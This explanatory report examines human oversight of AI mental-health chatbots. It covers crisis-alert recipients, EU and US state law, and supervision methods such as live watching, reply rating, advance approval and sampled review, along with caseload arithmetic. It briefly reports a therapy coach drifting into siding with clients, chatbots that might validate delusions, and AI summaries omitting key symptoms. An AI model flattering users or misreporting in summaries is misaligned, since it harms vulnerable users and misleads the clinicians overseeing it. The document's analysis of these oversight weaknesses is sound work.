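Other studies report higher figures, partly because they counted differently. Lowenstein, Bamgbose and colleagues (2017), in *Psychiatric Consultation at Your Fingertips*, found that doctors carried out the psychiatrist's advice in 38 of 50 (76 per cent) written electronic consultations. *Primary Care Psychiatry eConsults at a Rural Academic Medical Center* reported 94 per cent of 300 consultations, but it counted any consultation where the doctor carried out at least one recommendation. If doctors follow each recommendation 56 per cent of the time, they will follow at least one of two in about 81 per cent of consultations.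 The rural study also left out 43 consultations with no usable follow-up, and counting them all as failures would lower its figure to 82 per cent.

Doctors' reluctance does not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 18 rural consultations where nobody carried out any of the advice, the patient had refused it in 14 and the doctor in two. Lieng and colleagues found that differences between patients explained more than a quarter of the variation in follow-through, and differences between doctors almost none. Nineteen of their 123 patients had no appointment with the family doctor about their mental health during the study, so the doctor had little chance to act.

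These studies mostly concern non-urgent advice, and doctors presumably act faster when a patient is suicidal. But an AI service that sends alerts to someone without the means to act on them has the same problem. One remedy is to speak to the person who has to act. Lieng and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Burian and colleagues in which family doctors followed more of a hospital psychiatrist's advice after a phone call than after written notes alone. Paying for completed work may also help. The Washington researchers cite earlier evidence that clinics held more case reviews when part of their payment depended on them.

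### Therapists, crisis lines, friends and staff

Grow Therapy's alerts go to the client's own therapist. For a slow decline, the therapist is probably the best person to alert, because they know the client and can change the treatment. This works less well for the woman writing at two in the morning, whose therapist may be asleep and will be with other clients for much of the next day. Therapists who receive alerts therefore need a colleague to cover when they are unavailable, and clients need to know when nobody is monitoring the alerts.

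The simplest arrangement for a consumer chatbot is to show the number of a crisis line. Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, told users that it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading their messages in real time. When it detected worrying language, it repeated this and directed the user to human services. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes the system in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The message was honest and immediate, but the user still had to make the call at a moment when that might be very hard.

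Woebot also had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, and staff reviewed transcripts that the language detector had flagged. They had to report a serious event within 24 hours of learning of it, but this was not a deadline for reaching the user. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. This is weak evidence of safety. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would have about 12 suicides in a single month. A company that relies on user reports, surveys and flagged conversations could easily miss all of them.

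ChatGPT's arrangement also involves someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, launched in May. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and warns that OpenAI may notify that person. Trained reviewers then judge the case. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact an email, text message or app notification saying in general terms that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message links to guidance on difficult conversations but includes no extract from the chat.

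OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. That is fast compared with most mental health care, but it is only a target, and the announcement gives no data on actual review times or user outcomes. The target also excludes the hardest part, which is reaching the user through the contact. The contact may not see the message until morning, and the process OpenAI describes doesn't ask them to confirm that they reached the user. Coverage is also limited because the feature works only on personal accounts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, and users can remove their contact at any time.

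Parents can already receive alerts when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. A parent at home can check on the teenager in person right away, which an on-call clinician can't do. But teenagers don't choose who gets the alert, as adults do when they name a trusted contact, and in some families the parent is the reason for the distress. A service that alerts parents needs another way to get help to those teenagers.

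A service can also have its own clinicians respond to alerts. The staff in the Therabot trial and the care managers in the Pittsburgh programme came close to this. They worked for the service, had users' contact details and expected to make the calls. In theory, this arrangement protects users in danger best, but it is also the most expensive. Both examples come from research projects, and neither project measured the effects of the calls.

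Any of these services could publish how long users wait between an alert and a conversation with a person. They would need to report the longest waits as well as the average. In the study by Lowenstein and colleagues, psychiatrists answered family doctors in a median of one business day, compared with a median wait of 38 days for an in-person appointment, but the slowest reply took 30 days. An occasional late reply may be tolerable for routine advice, but after a crisis alert the slowest responses are the most likely to result in a death.

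### Users with no clinician

Chatbots are most likely to reach people who have no other support, but an alert is least likely to help them because it has no obvious recipient. The company may have no clinician to tell, and the user may have no friend to nominate. A clinic that has never seen the user has no record of them, no duty to respond and perhaps no free appointments.

Having a care team does not necessarily ensure adequate oversight of a chatbot. In the brief by Grando and Solomonides, the care team of an invented patient, Nico, recommended a chatbot without telling him that it was not a licensed clinician and could not manage a crisis. When his family raised concerns, the team could not see what he had told the chatbot or how it had replied. At discharge, the team could have agreed who would receive an alert and asked Nico what he would let that person see.

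If a company's users have no clinician, the company has to provide someone to receive the alerts. It could employ responders or pay a crisis service to call users who have agreed to this in advance. Showing a phone number is much cheaper, but it relies on the user to make the call. A responder may also keep someone safe for the night and then find nobody to refer them to, so the company would need an agreement with a clinic or enough staff to follow up with the person for some weeks.

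### The case against wide escalation

Escalation reduces users' privacy. Trusted Contact doesn't share the conversation with the friend it alerts, but reviewers at the company have to assess it. A clinician who receives an alert needs more detail than a friend does, and an ambulance crew needs an address. Nico lost privacy even without an escalation, because another company's platform stored his disclosures under unclear rules.

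Unwanted police contact is more serious because a visit from officers can frighten or humiliate someone who was never in danger, and it can end in serious harm if the person is psychotic. If police visited every user flagged at the hypothetical detector's middle setting, more than four in five visits would be unnecessary. No service should let a detector call the police without human review, and reviewers should involve emergency services only for immediate danger that a phone call cannot resolve.

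People may also stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they expect a stranger to be sent to their home. Wider escalation could then reach fewer people, even if the detector works as intended. Moving the hypothetical detector from its strict to its middle setting raised the number of crises it caught from 350 to 450. If that move led more than 22 per cent of users in crisis to stop disclosing, the service would catch fewer crises than before. Staff could not detect this from the alerts alone, because the users who stopped disclosing would appear to be well.

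A service could estimate the size of this effect by randomly assigning users to different response policies, explaining each policy honestly, and comparing how many people in each group report suicidal thoughts. A difference between the groups would show that the policy affects what users are willing to say, but it would not show which policy saves more lives.

These objections are strongest when the intervention is unexpected or forced, and much weaker when it is a phone call that the user agreed to when signing up. In the common case, where someone is not improving, offering an appointment invades little privacy and involves no police. A service that never escalated would protect users' privacy but leave some of them alone in danger, and few users would choose that if asked beforehand.

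### European law

The EU's AI Act applies its main human oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

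These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review.

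A therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device may be high-risk under the Act, but a company that offers a chatbot for general wellbeing, or a general assistant that people happen to confide in, may have no duty under Article 14. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the Act too broadly when it says that mental health applications in general are classed as high-risk.

Other provisions could delay or narrow the duties further. If a system is on the market before the start date, its operators generally have to comply only once its design changes significantly. For a chatbot that its developer updates every few months, whether the duties apply will depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing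 product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, which may include Article 14.

### American state laws

American states have mostly either banned AI therapy or required chatbots to respond to signs of suicide. Illinois bars therapists from using AI except for administrative work such as taking notes, and bars chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness or advertising that they do, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025) reports that Nevada has a similar ban, with civil penalties of $15,000. Five more states, including Maine and Colorado, passed restrictions in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado's law took effect on 12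 August. Utah instead lets therapy chatbots operate if they protect health information and disclose that they are not human, Newsday reports.

A ban can keep an unsafe product off the market, but it does not provide access to a therapist. Someone who can no longer use a therapy chatbot may confide in a general-purpose one, so the rules for companion chatbots also matter.

New York's rules have been in force since 5 November 2025. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* explains that companion chatbots must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. At a minimum, they must detect statements about either and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbots must also remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and the state can fine operators $15,000 a day, according to Quartz (2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws*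 (2026) reports that California has required companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and special protections for minors since 1 January 2026.

### Time and authority to act

The EU's rules go some way towards ensuring that human overseers can do the job. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. These requirements, together with the power under Article 14 to override and stop the system, give overseers real authority over the AI.

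Neither article mentions time. A regulator might interpret "necessary support" to include enough hours, but Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to manage its own resources. A hospital could appoint a well-trained psychiatrist with full power to stop a chatbot, then schedule her to see patients from nine to five. She would appear to meet the requirements for competence, training and authority, but an alert at ten in the morning might wait until evening.

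A person who can stop an AI system may still be unable to help its user. They can prevent the next harmful reply, but Article 14 does not require them to have the user's phone number, permission to call or a clinic to refer the user to. An operator can meet New York's minimum requirements without involving a human at the company, by using software that recognises a suicidal statement and refers the user to a hotline. No one has to find out whether the user called.

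Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring services to name who responds to alerts at each hour of the day and what that person may do without asking permission. They could also require services to report how long staff take to respond to alerts and how many users they reach. Clinicians have reason to want such rules because, under the guide to clinician-facing tools, they are accountable for care decisions that AI informs, even if their employer hasn't given them time to check the AI's output.

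## What supervisors can realistically monitor

The psychiatrist in Mina's case knew only what the care manager told him and what he could see in the registry. An AI service can store every conversation in full, so its supervisors could in theory read everything, but few would have the time. Researchers and companies have tried several ways to use supervisors' limited time. A doctor can watch each chat live, rate each reply soon after it goes out, or approve the AI's advice before the patient sees it. Clinicians can also read a sample of conversations while software screens the rest. The studies of live watching, rating and approval described here come from general medicine, so they are better evidence of what a supervisor can see than of how safe a suicidal user would be.

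### Watching every chat live

AMIE is a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One of seven doctors watched each chat live over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the doctor's camera off. The doctor was to stop the chat if the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, or asked to stop, or if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.

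None of the supervisors stopped a chat, but with only 100 chats, the study can't rule out that serious problems occur in about 3 per cent of them. At that rate, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of seeing none in 100 chats. A service with 100,000 conversations would have about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, when nothing has gone wrong in a number of independent cases, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by that number. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to a faster model because replies had become slow. Each model had only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one is nearer 6 per cent.

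The figure of zero also counts only the times a doctor stopped a chat. Doctors spoke up about the content of three chats: they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency in one, explained when to seek emergency care in another, and corrected AMIE in the third when it described a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the doctor talked with the patient and could correct any other mistakes the AI had made. A service that adopted the chatbot without this conversation would give its patients weaker protection than those in Boston had.

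Those patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. One participant gave another reason for the appointment, but during the chat it emerged that they wanted help with a mental health problem. Any service that screens people by their stated complaint should expect this. Even without the exclusion, 100 chats would be too few to test how the system handles a crisis. If 1 conversation in 200 involves a crisis, as in the hypothetical service used earlier to illustrate false alerts, 100 conversations have a 61 per cent chance of including none.

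Patients knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged patients from challenging the system, for example with things they had read online. In mental health care, it might also discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts, so supervisors could miss them.

Watching chats live gives a supervisor the best chance of stepping in before a bad reply does damage, but it takes a doctor's full attention for one patient at a time. It is also a poor way to find patterns. Each doctor in Boston watched about 14 chats on average. If AMIE had made the same mistake in one chat in 20, a typical supervisor would probably have seen it once or not at all, and could easily have taken it for an isolated error.

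### Rating each reply after it goes out

Alan, a French health insurer, lets its members put medical questions to a doctor by chat. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week test of Mo that autumn. Members could start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If they chose Mo, a doctor had to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. The doctor could stop Mo at any time, or hide a reply and take over. At the end, the doctor reviewed the whole conversation and wrote to the patient.

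The patient has usually read Mo's reply before the doctor rates it, so the rating is not approval in advance. Mo typically answered in about 12 seconds, and patients wrote back in about a minute. Mo sent roughly four messages per completed conversation, so a conversation could be over in five or six minutes, well before the deadline for rating its first reply. Utah requires advance approval for Legion Health's first 250 prescription renewals. Doing the same for every chat reply would ensure that a doctor saw it before the patient did, but it would slow the chat. When Alan's doctors answered patients themselves, their typical reply took 4.8 minutes.

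Mo sent 1,265 messages. Doctors rated 45 of them (3.6 per cent) as poor and hid three, and Lizée and colleagues report no harm from the hidden messages. In one of the 298 completed conversations, the doctor found a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. These results are good, but they include only the errors that doctors noticed. Each rating came from the doctor assigned to the conversation, with no second, independent rating, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Alan funded the study and employs all but one of its authors.

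Reading replies one at a time also works better for catching factual errors than problems that build up gradually. Over many turns, Grow Therapy's coach came to side with clients in their quarrels, and a reviewer might have found each reply acceptable. Doctors at Alan had to read the complete dialogue at the end, which gave them a chance to notice gradual drift within a conversation, but they would still have missed drift that developed over weeks and several conversations.

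Alan's rules required a human to handle any conversation with signs of mental distress, and the AI did the sorting. It set aside 640 of 1,566 conversations, including some about insurance and paperwork. If the AI missed someone's distress, the doctor reading its replies could still notice. A company that copies the automatic sorting but does not have a doctor read every reply would lose this second check for the people Alan considered unsuitable for its chatbot.

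### Approving advice before the patient sees it

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google researchers' test of g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them personal medical advice. A separate part of the system checks each reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. After the interview, the system writes a structured summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up. The doctor can do this at any convenient time, because the patient gets no advice until the review is finished.

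The study used 60 invented cases played by actors. Early-career doctors, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed actors with the same cases under the same restriction. The supervising doctors did not know whether a person or the AI had done an interview.

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full consultation by text. That figure is approximate because the consultation times come from an earlier study. Reviewing the AI's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human ones, probably because the AI wrote longer notes.

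The doctors' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3 per cent of cases, including 21.7 per cent in which they made it worse. In a set of 60, that means four diagnoses improved, 13 got worse and 43 stayed about as good as before. Independent experts approved of the final decision in 50 per cent of cases. In another 43.3 per cent they thought the doctor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent they thought the doctor had too little information to decide.

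One explanation is that the AI's diagnoses left little to improve. In an automated comparison with the correct answers, g-AMIE listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7 per cent of cases, against 53.3 per cent for the early-career doctors and 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Changing a correct diagnosis can only make it worse. The supervising doctors' edits improved 17 to 20 per cent of the human interviewers' diagnoses, which fits this explanation. However, Vedadi and colleagues point out that chance alone tends to pull very good and very poor results towards the average.

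The supervising doctors also had no special training for the task and could not contact the patient directly, which some of them wanted to do. Many of their edits, such as correcting an invented detail or telling the patient to seek more urgent care, would not affect a rating of the diagnosis. The study therefore shows that a doctor's signature is weak evidence of a correct decision, not that a doctor's review is worthless. The doctors accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases, while the experts endorsed only half of the decisions. All the authors work for Google's parent company, which had no obvious interest in finding that supervision adds so little to its own product's diagnoses, or that half the supervised decisions fell short.

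A reviewer who sees a case only after the interview also can't see answers to questions that nobody asked. The case writers listed ten warning symptoms for each case, and g-AMIE asked about 64 per cent of them on average, more than either human group. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, but if nobody asks about suicidal thoughts, the transcript may show no sign of them.

Requiring approval helps because someone then has to open the file. In the Boston clinic, staff sent each patient's chat to the doctor or nurse practitioner due to see them, but no later step required anyone to read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, these clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to look at the chat before the appointment.

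In mental health care, advance approval suits decisions that can wait and have clear boundaries, such as starting an antidepressant or moving a patient up a step. It suits therapy poorly because the conversation is itself the treatment. Suppose a frightened man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and it replies that his suspicions sound reasonable. The reply contains no diagnosis or treatment recommendation, so g-AMIE's rule might well allow it, and a doctor would read it hours later, if at all. Even in ordinary medicine, it is unclear what counts as medical advice. When Vedadi and colleagues had three people label the turns in earlier AMIE dialogues for medical advice, agreement was only 80 per cent.

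### Screening everything and reading a sample

Grow Therapy's coach held 352,649 conversations in ten months, far too many for clinicians to read. Scult and colleagues describe how the company divides monitoring between software and therapists. As the coaching model processes each client message, the second AI model that alerts therapists checks it for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. For lesser concerns, the system asks the client about their safety and suggests sources of help. For serious ones, it also pauses the conversation and shows a crisis line number, and the therapist decides whether the client can use the coach again.

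Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset, giving priority to conversations with a safety alert and sampling low-scoring and unusually long ones more heavily. They also read some unflagged conversations chosen at random. This random sample is easy to cut when staff are busy, but without it the company would learn only about the kinds of failure its software can already detect.

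The human reviewers noticed that the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services when they didn't need them, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to side with clients. Scult and colleagues report that later checks confirmed an improvement in both cases.

Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The flags are clearly better than picking conversations at random, but this ratio doesn't show how many poor conversations they miss. Suppose the software flags 10 per cent of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers would judge 20 per cent of the flagged ones and 5 per cent of the others to be poor. The flagged group then contains 2,000 poor conversations and the unflagged group 4,500, so the flags miss more than two thirds of the poor conversations. If the software flagged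 30 per cent with the same ratio, it would miss a little over a third. Scult and colleagues say that the flags catch a substantial proportion of quality concerns, but they don't give the share of conversations flagged, which is needed to check this.

The paper also does not report how many conversations clinicians read, how many crises the safety model missed or whether any client came to harm. It is unclear whether reviewers knew a conversation's automatic score when they judged it; if they did, this could have inflated the fourfold ratio. Because the authors have ties to the company, independent figures on these points would be particularly valuable. The paper is unusually detailed and useful as an account of how a company can organise oversight, but much weaker as evidence that the oversight works.

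The overall measures need similar care. According to the software's ratings, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9 per cent of conversations, and were more motivated or readier to act by the end of 64.9 per cent. But a client may feel better after a coach agrees that everyone else is to blame, so the excessive agreement that reviewers worked to remove could have raised these figures. Flattery would be less likely to improve weekly PHQ-9 scores, which would also show whether clients were still better a month later.

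### How many conversations a reviewer has to read

The arithmetic for a random sample is the same as for AMIE's 100 chats. If a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations, the chance that a sample contains no examples of it is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of conversations read. A reviewer therefore has to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

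| Failure occurs in | Chance of seeing it in 100 reviews | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 63% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 1% | 10% | 30,000 |

For a large service, the sample sizes in the last column barely depend on its total number of conversations. A sample of 3,000 looks manageable for Grow Therapy, at less than 1 per cent of its total, but a start-up with 5,000 conversations would have to read more than half of them. Neither could realistically detect rare failures by sampling. A failure in 1 of 10,000 conversations would have happened about 35 times at Grow Therapy in those ten months, and if the failure was encouraging someone to end their life, any one of those cases could have been fatal.

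These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read twice as many conversations. A sample of 3,000 conversations from 200 heavy users is also less informative than one from 3,000 different people. Finding a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since one failure in 3,000 reviews is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 540 and 1 in 120,000.

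Reviewers can find harmful replies much faster if they know which conversations to check. Suppose 1 per cent of a service's conversations are with people who have delusions, and the chatbot reinforces the delusion in one in ten of these. That is 1 in 1,000 of all conversations, so a clinician reading at random would need to review about 3,000 to be fairly sure of finding one. A clinician who read only this group's conversations would need to review about 30. Grow Therapy could select conversations this way because each client has a therapist who knows their history. The developer of a stand-alone chatbot seldom knows a user's diagnosis and would have to rely on software to find the right conversations, which would miss some of them.

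Random sampling, like weekly caseload review, is too slow for emergencies because a user may have acted on a bad reply weeks before a clinician reads it. Supervisors can use it to check the system, but a service also needs live screening.

### Why one bad conversation can reveal many

Supervisors can learn much more from a sample of a chatbot's conversations than from a sample of a care manager's, because the same model and instructions handle every chatbot conversation. Users who say similar things are likely to get similar replies, so a failure in one conversation is a reason to suspect others. A care manager who forgets to ask about suicidal thoughts one afternoon may have been tired, so the lapse is weak evidence about how she treats her other patients and even weaker evidence about how her colleagues treat theirs.

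A developer can also test that suspicion by sending the model the same conversation 100 times, because its replies vary, and counting how often the failure recurs. If it recurs 30 times, the developer can change the user's age, wording or earlier messages to find out what triggers it, then search past conversations for people who may have received the same bad advice. Nobody can replay a session with a human therapist this way. For an AI service, the main purpose of reading 3,000 conversations is therefore to discover the failure, and controlled tests can then establish how common it is with much less work than further reading.

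Reviewers noticed in individual conversations that Grow Therapy's coach was one-sided before the company's team found the shared cause, which was the length of the coach's memory. A shared fault may affect hundreds of users before anyone notices it.

Developers can find failures before real users encounter them. Grow Therapy tests new versions with simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than the prescribed dose of his medication. Alan's team did the same before releasing Mo, and deliberately included a high share of rare cases and emergencies. A few hundred such tests can cover situations that a random sample might contain once a year. But the tests cover only what their designers think of, and clinicians spotted the coach's one-sidedness by reading real conversations.

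Shared causes also mean that evidence about a model goes out of date all at once. A care manager changes slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight, as happened halfway through the AMIE study. Three thousand conversations without a problem on the old model are weak evidence about the new one. After a major update, a service should restart its random sample from zero and review more conversations for a while.

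### Relying on summaries

A supervisor with many users will not read transcripts for most of them. The AI will probably write a summary of each case, as g-AMIE does, and the supervisor will use it to decide whether to look further. Supervisors of human therapists already work this way. They seldom hear a session and mostly rely on the therapist's account. Researchers have compared such accounts with recordings.

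Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, studied 100 recorded therapy sessions with young people, led by 36 clinicians in the Philadelphia area. After each session, the clinician filled in a questionnaire about which of 12 cognitive behavioural therapy techniques they had used. The clinicians had received a manual with examples and half an hour of training on the questionnaire. They reported a median of seven techniques, while independent raters who listened to the recordings heard three.

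Clinicians with more years of experience reported using more techniques than less experienced clinicians, but the recordings showed them using fewer. A supervisor who relied on the reports would have worried about the wrong people. If all the clinicians had exaggerated by the same amount, the reports could still have shown a supervisor who needed help. The number of techniques is fairly simple to report correctly, though it isn't a measure of quality, since a session that concentrates on one technique may be excellent.

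Other research is more favourable to self-report. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) compared therapists' reports with observers' ratings for 165 sessions recorded at a New York clinic between 2007 and 2012. Agreement was excellent (0.76, where 1 is perfect). However, the 18 therapists overstated how much they used the techniques when they saw a client alone, and agreement was poor (0.31) on whether they had explored underlying family themes such as trust and loyalty. Family therapists seem able to report reliably on concrete actions, such as setting house rules with a parent, but less able to judge subtler work.

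Supervisors' judgements may also be too generous. In *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers*, a study of treatment for drug problems, both supervisors and therapists rated the therapists' work more favourably than independent observers did. This is a reason to have someone outside the company read part of the sample.

Not all the reasons for these errors apply to AI. A therapist writes from memory and has a reputation to protect, while an AI system can write its summary with the whole transcript available. In the g-AMIE study, the AI's notes contained invented details about as often as the human interviewers' notes contained misremembered ones. But a system that doesn't recognize that something is important during a conversation may well leave it out of the summary for the same reason. In one g-AMIE summary, the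 AI omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because of the omission, reasoning that would have seemed sound to a doctor who read only the summary.

In that study the transcript was on the same screen, so the doctor could check. The main practical advantage of AI over human front-line workers is that a chatbot's transcript already exists, while recording therapists requires equipment, consent and trained listeners. A service could have a clinician compare a random sample of summaries with the full conversations, and publish how often the summary left out something that would have changed the decision. Summaries could also quote the user's exact words about death, self-harm or strange beliefs, instead of paraphrasing them as "low mood" or "stress".

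Reviewers may not need to read every transcript in full to judge a chatbot's general manner. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* describes work by Caperton and colleagues on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Raters who heard a random third of a session, about nine minutes, agreed almost as closely as raters did on whole sessions. Relying on such samples to find serious failures would be dangerous, because a reviewer who reads a random third of a chat will miss a single harmful reply about two times in three.

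The trial that included the Philadelphia sessions also tested two other methods, in which clinicians either acted out what they had done with a simulated client or answered an interviewer's questions with the patient's chart in front of them. Both matched the recordings more closely than the questionnaire did. A supervisor could adapt the role play for a chatbot by testing it with a simulated user, which would show how the chatbot behaves without relying on its own description.

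In collaborative care, the PHQ-9 gives some protection against a care manager's mistaken account because patients answer it themselves. If a care manager reports good progress but the patient's score is still 18, the consultant has a reason to ask more questions. An AI service can keep this protection by sending users' answers straight to the registry. If the chatbot instead asks the questions in conversation and infers whether "pretty rough, I suppose" means "several days" or "nearly every day", the summary and the score that should check it would come from the same system and could be wrong in the same way.

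## How many users one supervisor can cover

The number of users one supervisor can cover is limited by the time it takes to read samples, check summaries and answer alerts. Collaborative care has long had to set a similar limit for its care managers, usually by working out how many hours a care manager can spend on patients and dividing those hours among the caseload.

### Eighty patients per care manager

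The AIMS Center's *Caseload Size Guidance for Behavioral Health Care Managers* (2025) suggests a caseload of about 80 patients for a full-time care manager if most patients have depression or anxiety, and about 60 if many have more complex conditions such as bipolar disorder or opioid addiction. The lower figure also suits care managers who treat children or older people, because the patients' families need time too. Those who work online can have a caseload closer to 80, partly because fewer patients miss appointments.

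Both figures assume that a care manager spends 75 per cent of working time on direct care, or 130 hours a month. That allows 98 minutes a month for each patient in a caseload of 80, or 130 minutes in a caseload of 60. The number of contacts hardly differs (3.3 per patient a month with the larger caseload and 3.6 with the smaller), so most of the extra time goes into longer appointments. A care manager with 60 patients has time for 55 one-hour visits a month, compared with 20 for one with 80 patients.

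This arithmetic shows that the work fits into the month, but not that 98 minutes is enough for a depressed patient or that 70 would be too few. The AIMS Center says it drew on existing programmes and earlier studies, but the two studies it lists are about missed appointments and whether clinics kept their programmes going. It also says a caseload has to be large enough to sustain the programme financially, so 80 was chosen partly for financial reasons. An AI company that adopted 80 would be copying a compromise between cost and quality from a different kind of work.

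### Caseload size and relapse in psychosis

The treatment of psychosis provides better evidence on whether caseload size affects patients. Williams, Penington and colleagues (2025), in *Critical components of 'Early Intervention in Psychosis'*, followed 14,874 patients of England's early intervention services for three years. Each patient had a care coordinator, who organises their treatment and usually knows them well. Relapse meant admission to a psychiatric hospital or referral to a crisis team, and its rate was 2 per cent higher for each additional person on a coordinator's caseload (hazard ratio 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.02).

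The two per cent effect adds up. Williams and colleagues estimate that patients were roughly 25 per cent less likely to relapse over three years with a caseload of 15, the English standard, than with one above 25. The median caseload in their data was 17.4.

The study was not randomised, and it measured caseload as an average for each service. Services with small caseloads may also have had more money or more stable staffing, and the analysis could not fully separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of caseload.

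An older randomised trial, UK700, assigned people with psychosis to case managers who had either 12 to 15 patients or 30 to 35. The smaller caseloads did not reduce time in hospital or improve clinical outcomes. Williams and colleagues point out that these patients had been ill for longer and had already been in hospital, so they may have had less to gain than people in the first years of psychosis. That is plausible, but the trial is still a reason to treat the 2 per cent figure with caution.

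UK700's activity records also show that a nominal caseload can be a poor guide to the care people receive. In the small-caseload group, only 40 per cent of patients saw their case manager as often as a caseload of 15 or fewer would imply. Another 21 per cent had as few visits as they would expect from a case manager with 30 or more patients. A company that advertises one clinician for every 500 users could have the same problem on a larger scale.

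Both studies concern front-line workers with far fewer than 80 patients. They give some reason to think that assigning a worker too many patients can harm those who are seriously ill, but they can't establish how many users a clinician supervising a chatbot can cover.

### One hour of a psychiatrist's time

The psychiatric consultant's position is closer to that clinician's. The AIMS Center recommends two to three hours of consultant time a week for each care manager with a full caseload. The caseload review takes one hour, preparation takes another 30 to 60 minutes, and notes, follow-up and unscheduled questions take the rest.

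A psychiatrist who spent a 40-hour week only on supervision could cover 13 care managers at three hours each and, through them, more than 1,000 patients. At two hours each, the psychiatrist could cover 20 care managers and 1,600 patients. These ratios depend on the care managers, who each spend 130 hours a month with patients and decide what the psychiatrist needs to hear, so a company could not use the ratios to prove that one clinician can safely oversee 1,000 chatbot users.

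A weekly hour of review allows an average of 45 seconds for each of 80 patients, so the team has to choose whom to discuss. Bauer, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Systematic Case Review in Collaborative Care*, observed 16 review meetings in which the time spent on one patient ranged from under a minute to half an hour, with a median of three minutes. They estimate that a psychiatrist typically needs four to eight minutes to recommend a treatment, and up to 20 for a new or complicated patient. In its training slides, the University of Washington (2020) advises teams to aim for four to six patients an hour. At that pace, a team that took patients in turn would need 13 to 20 weeks to review all 80.

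Bauer and colleagues also recommend a review every four weeks for patients who are not improving. If half of the 80 patients are not improving, ten are due for review each week. At four to eight minutes each, these reviews take 40 to 80 minutes a week, and new patients need additional time. The share not improving could be higher than half, since about two thirds of patients in the Washington State programme had not improved enough after eight weeks.

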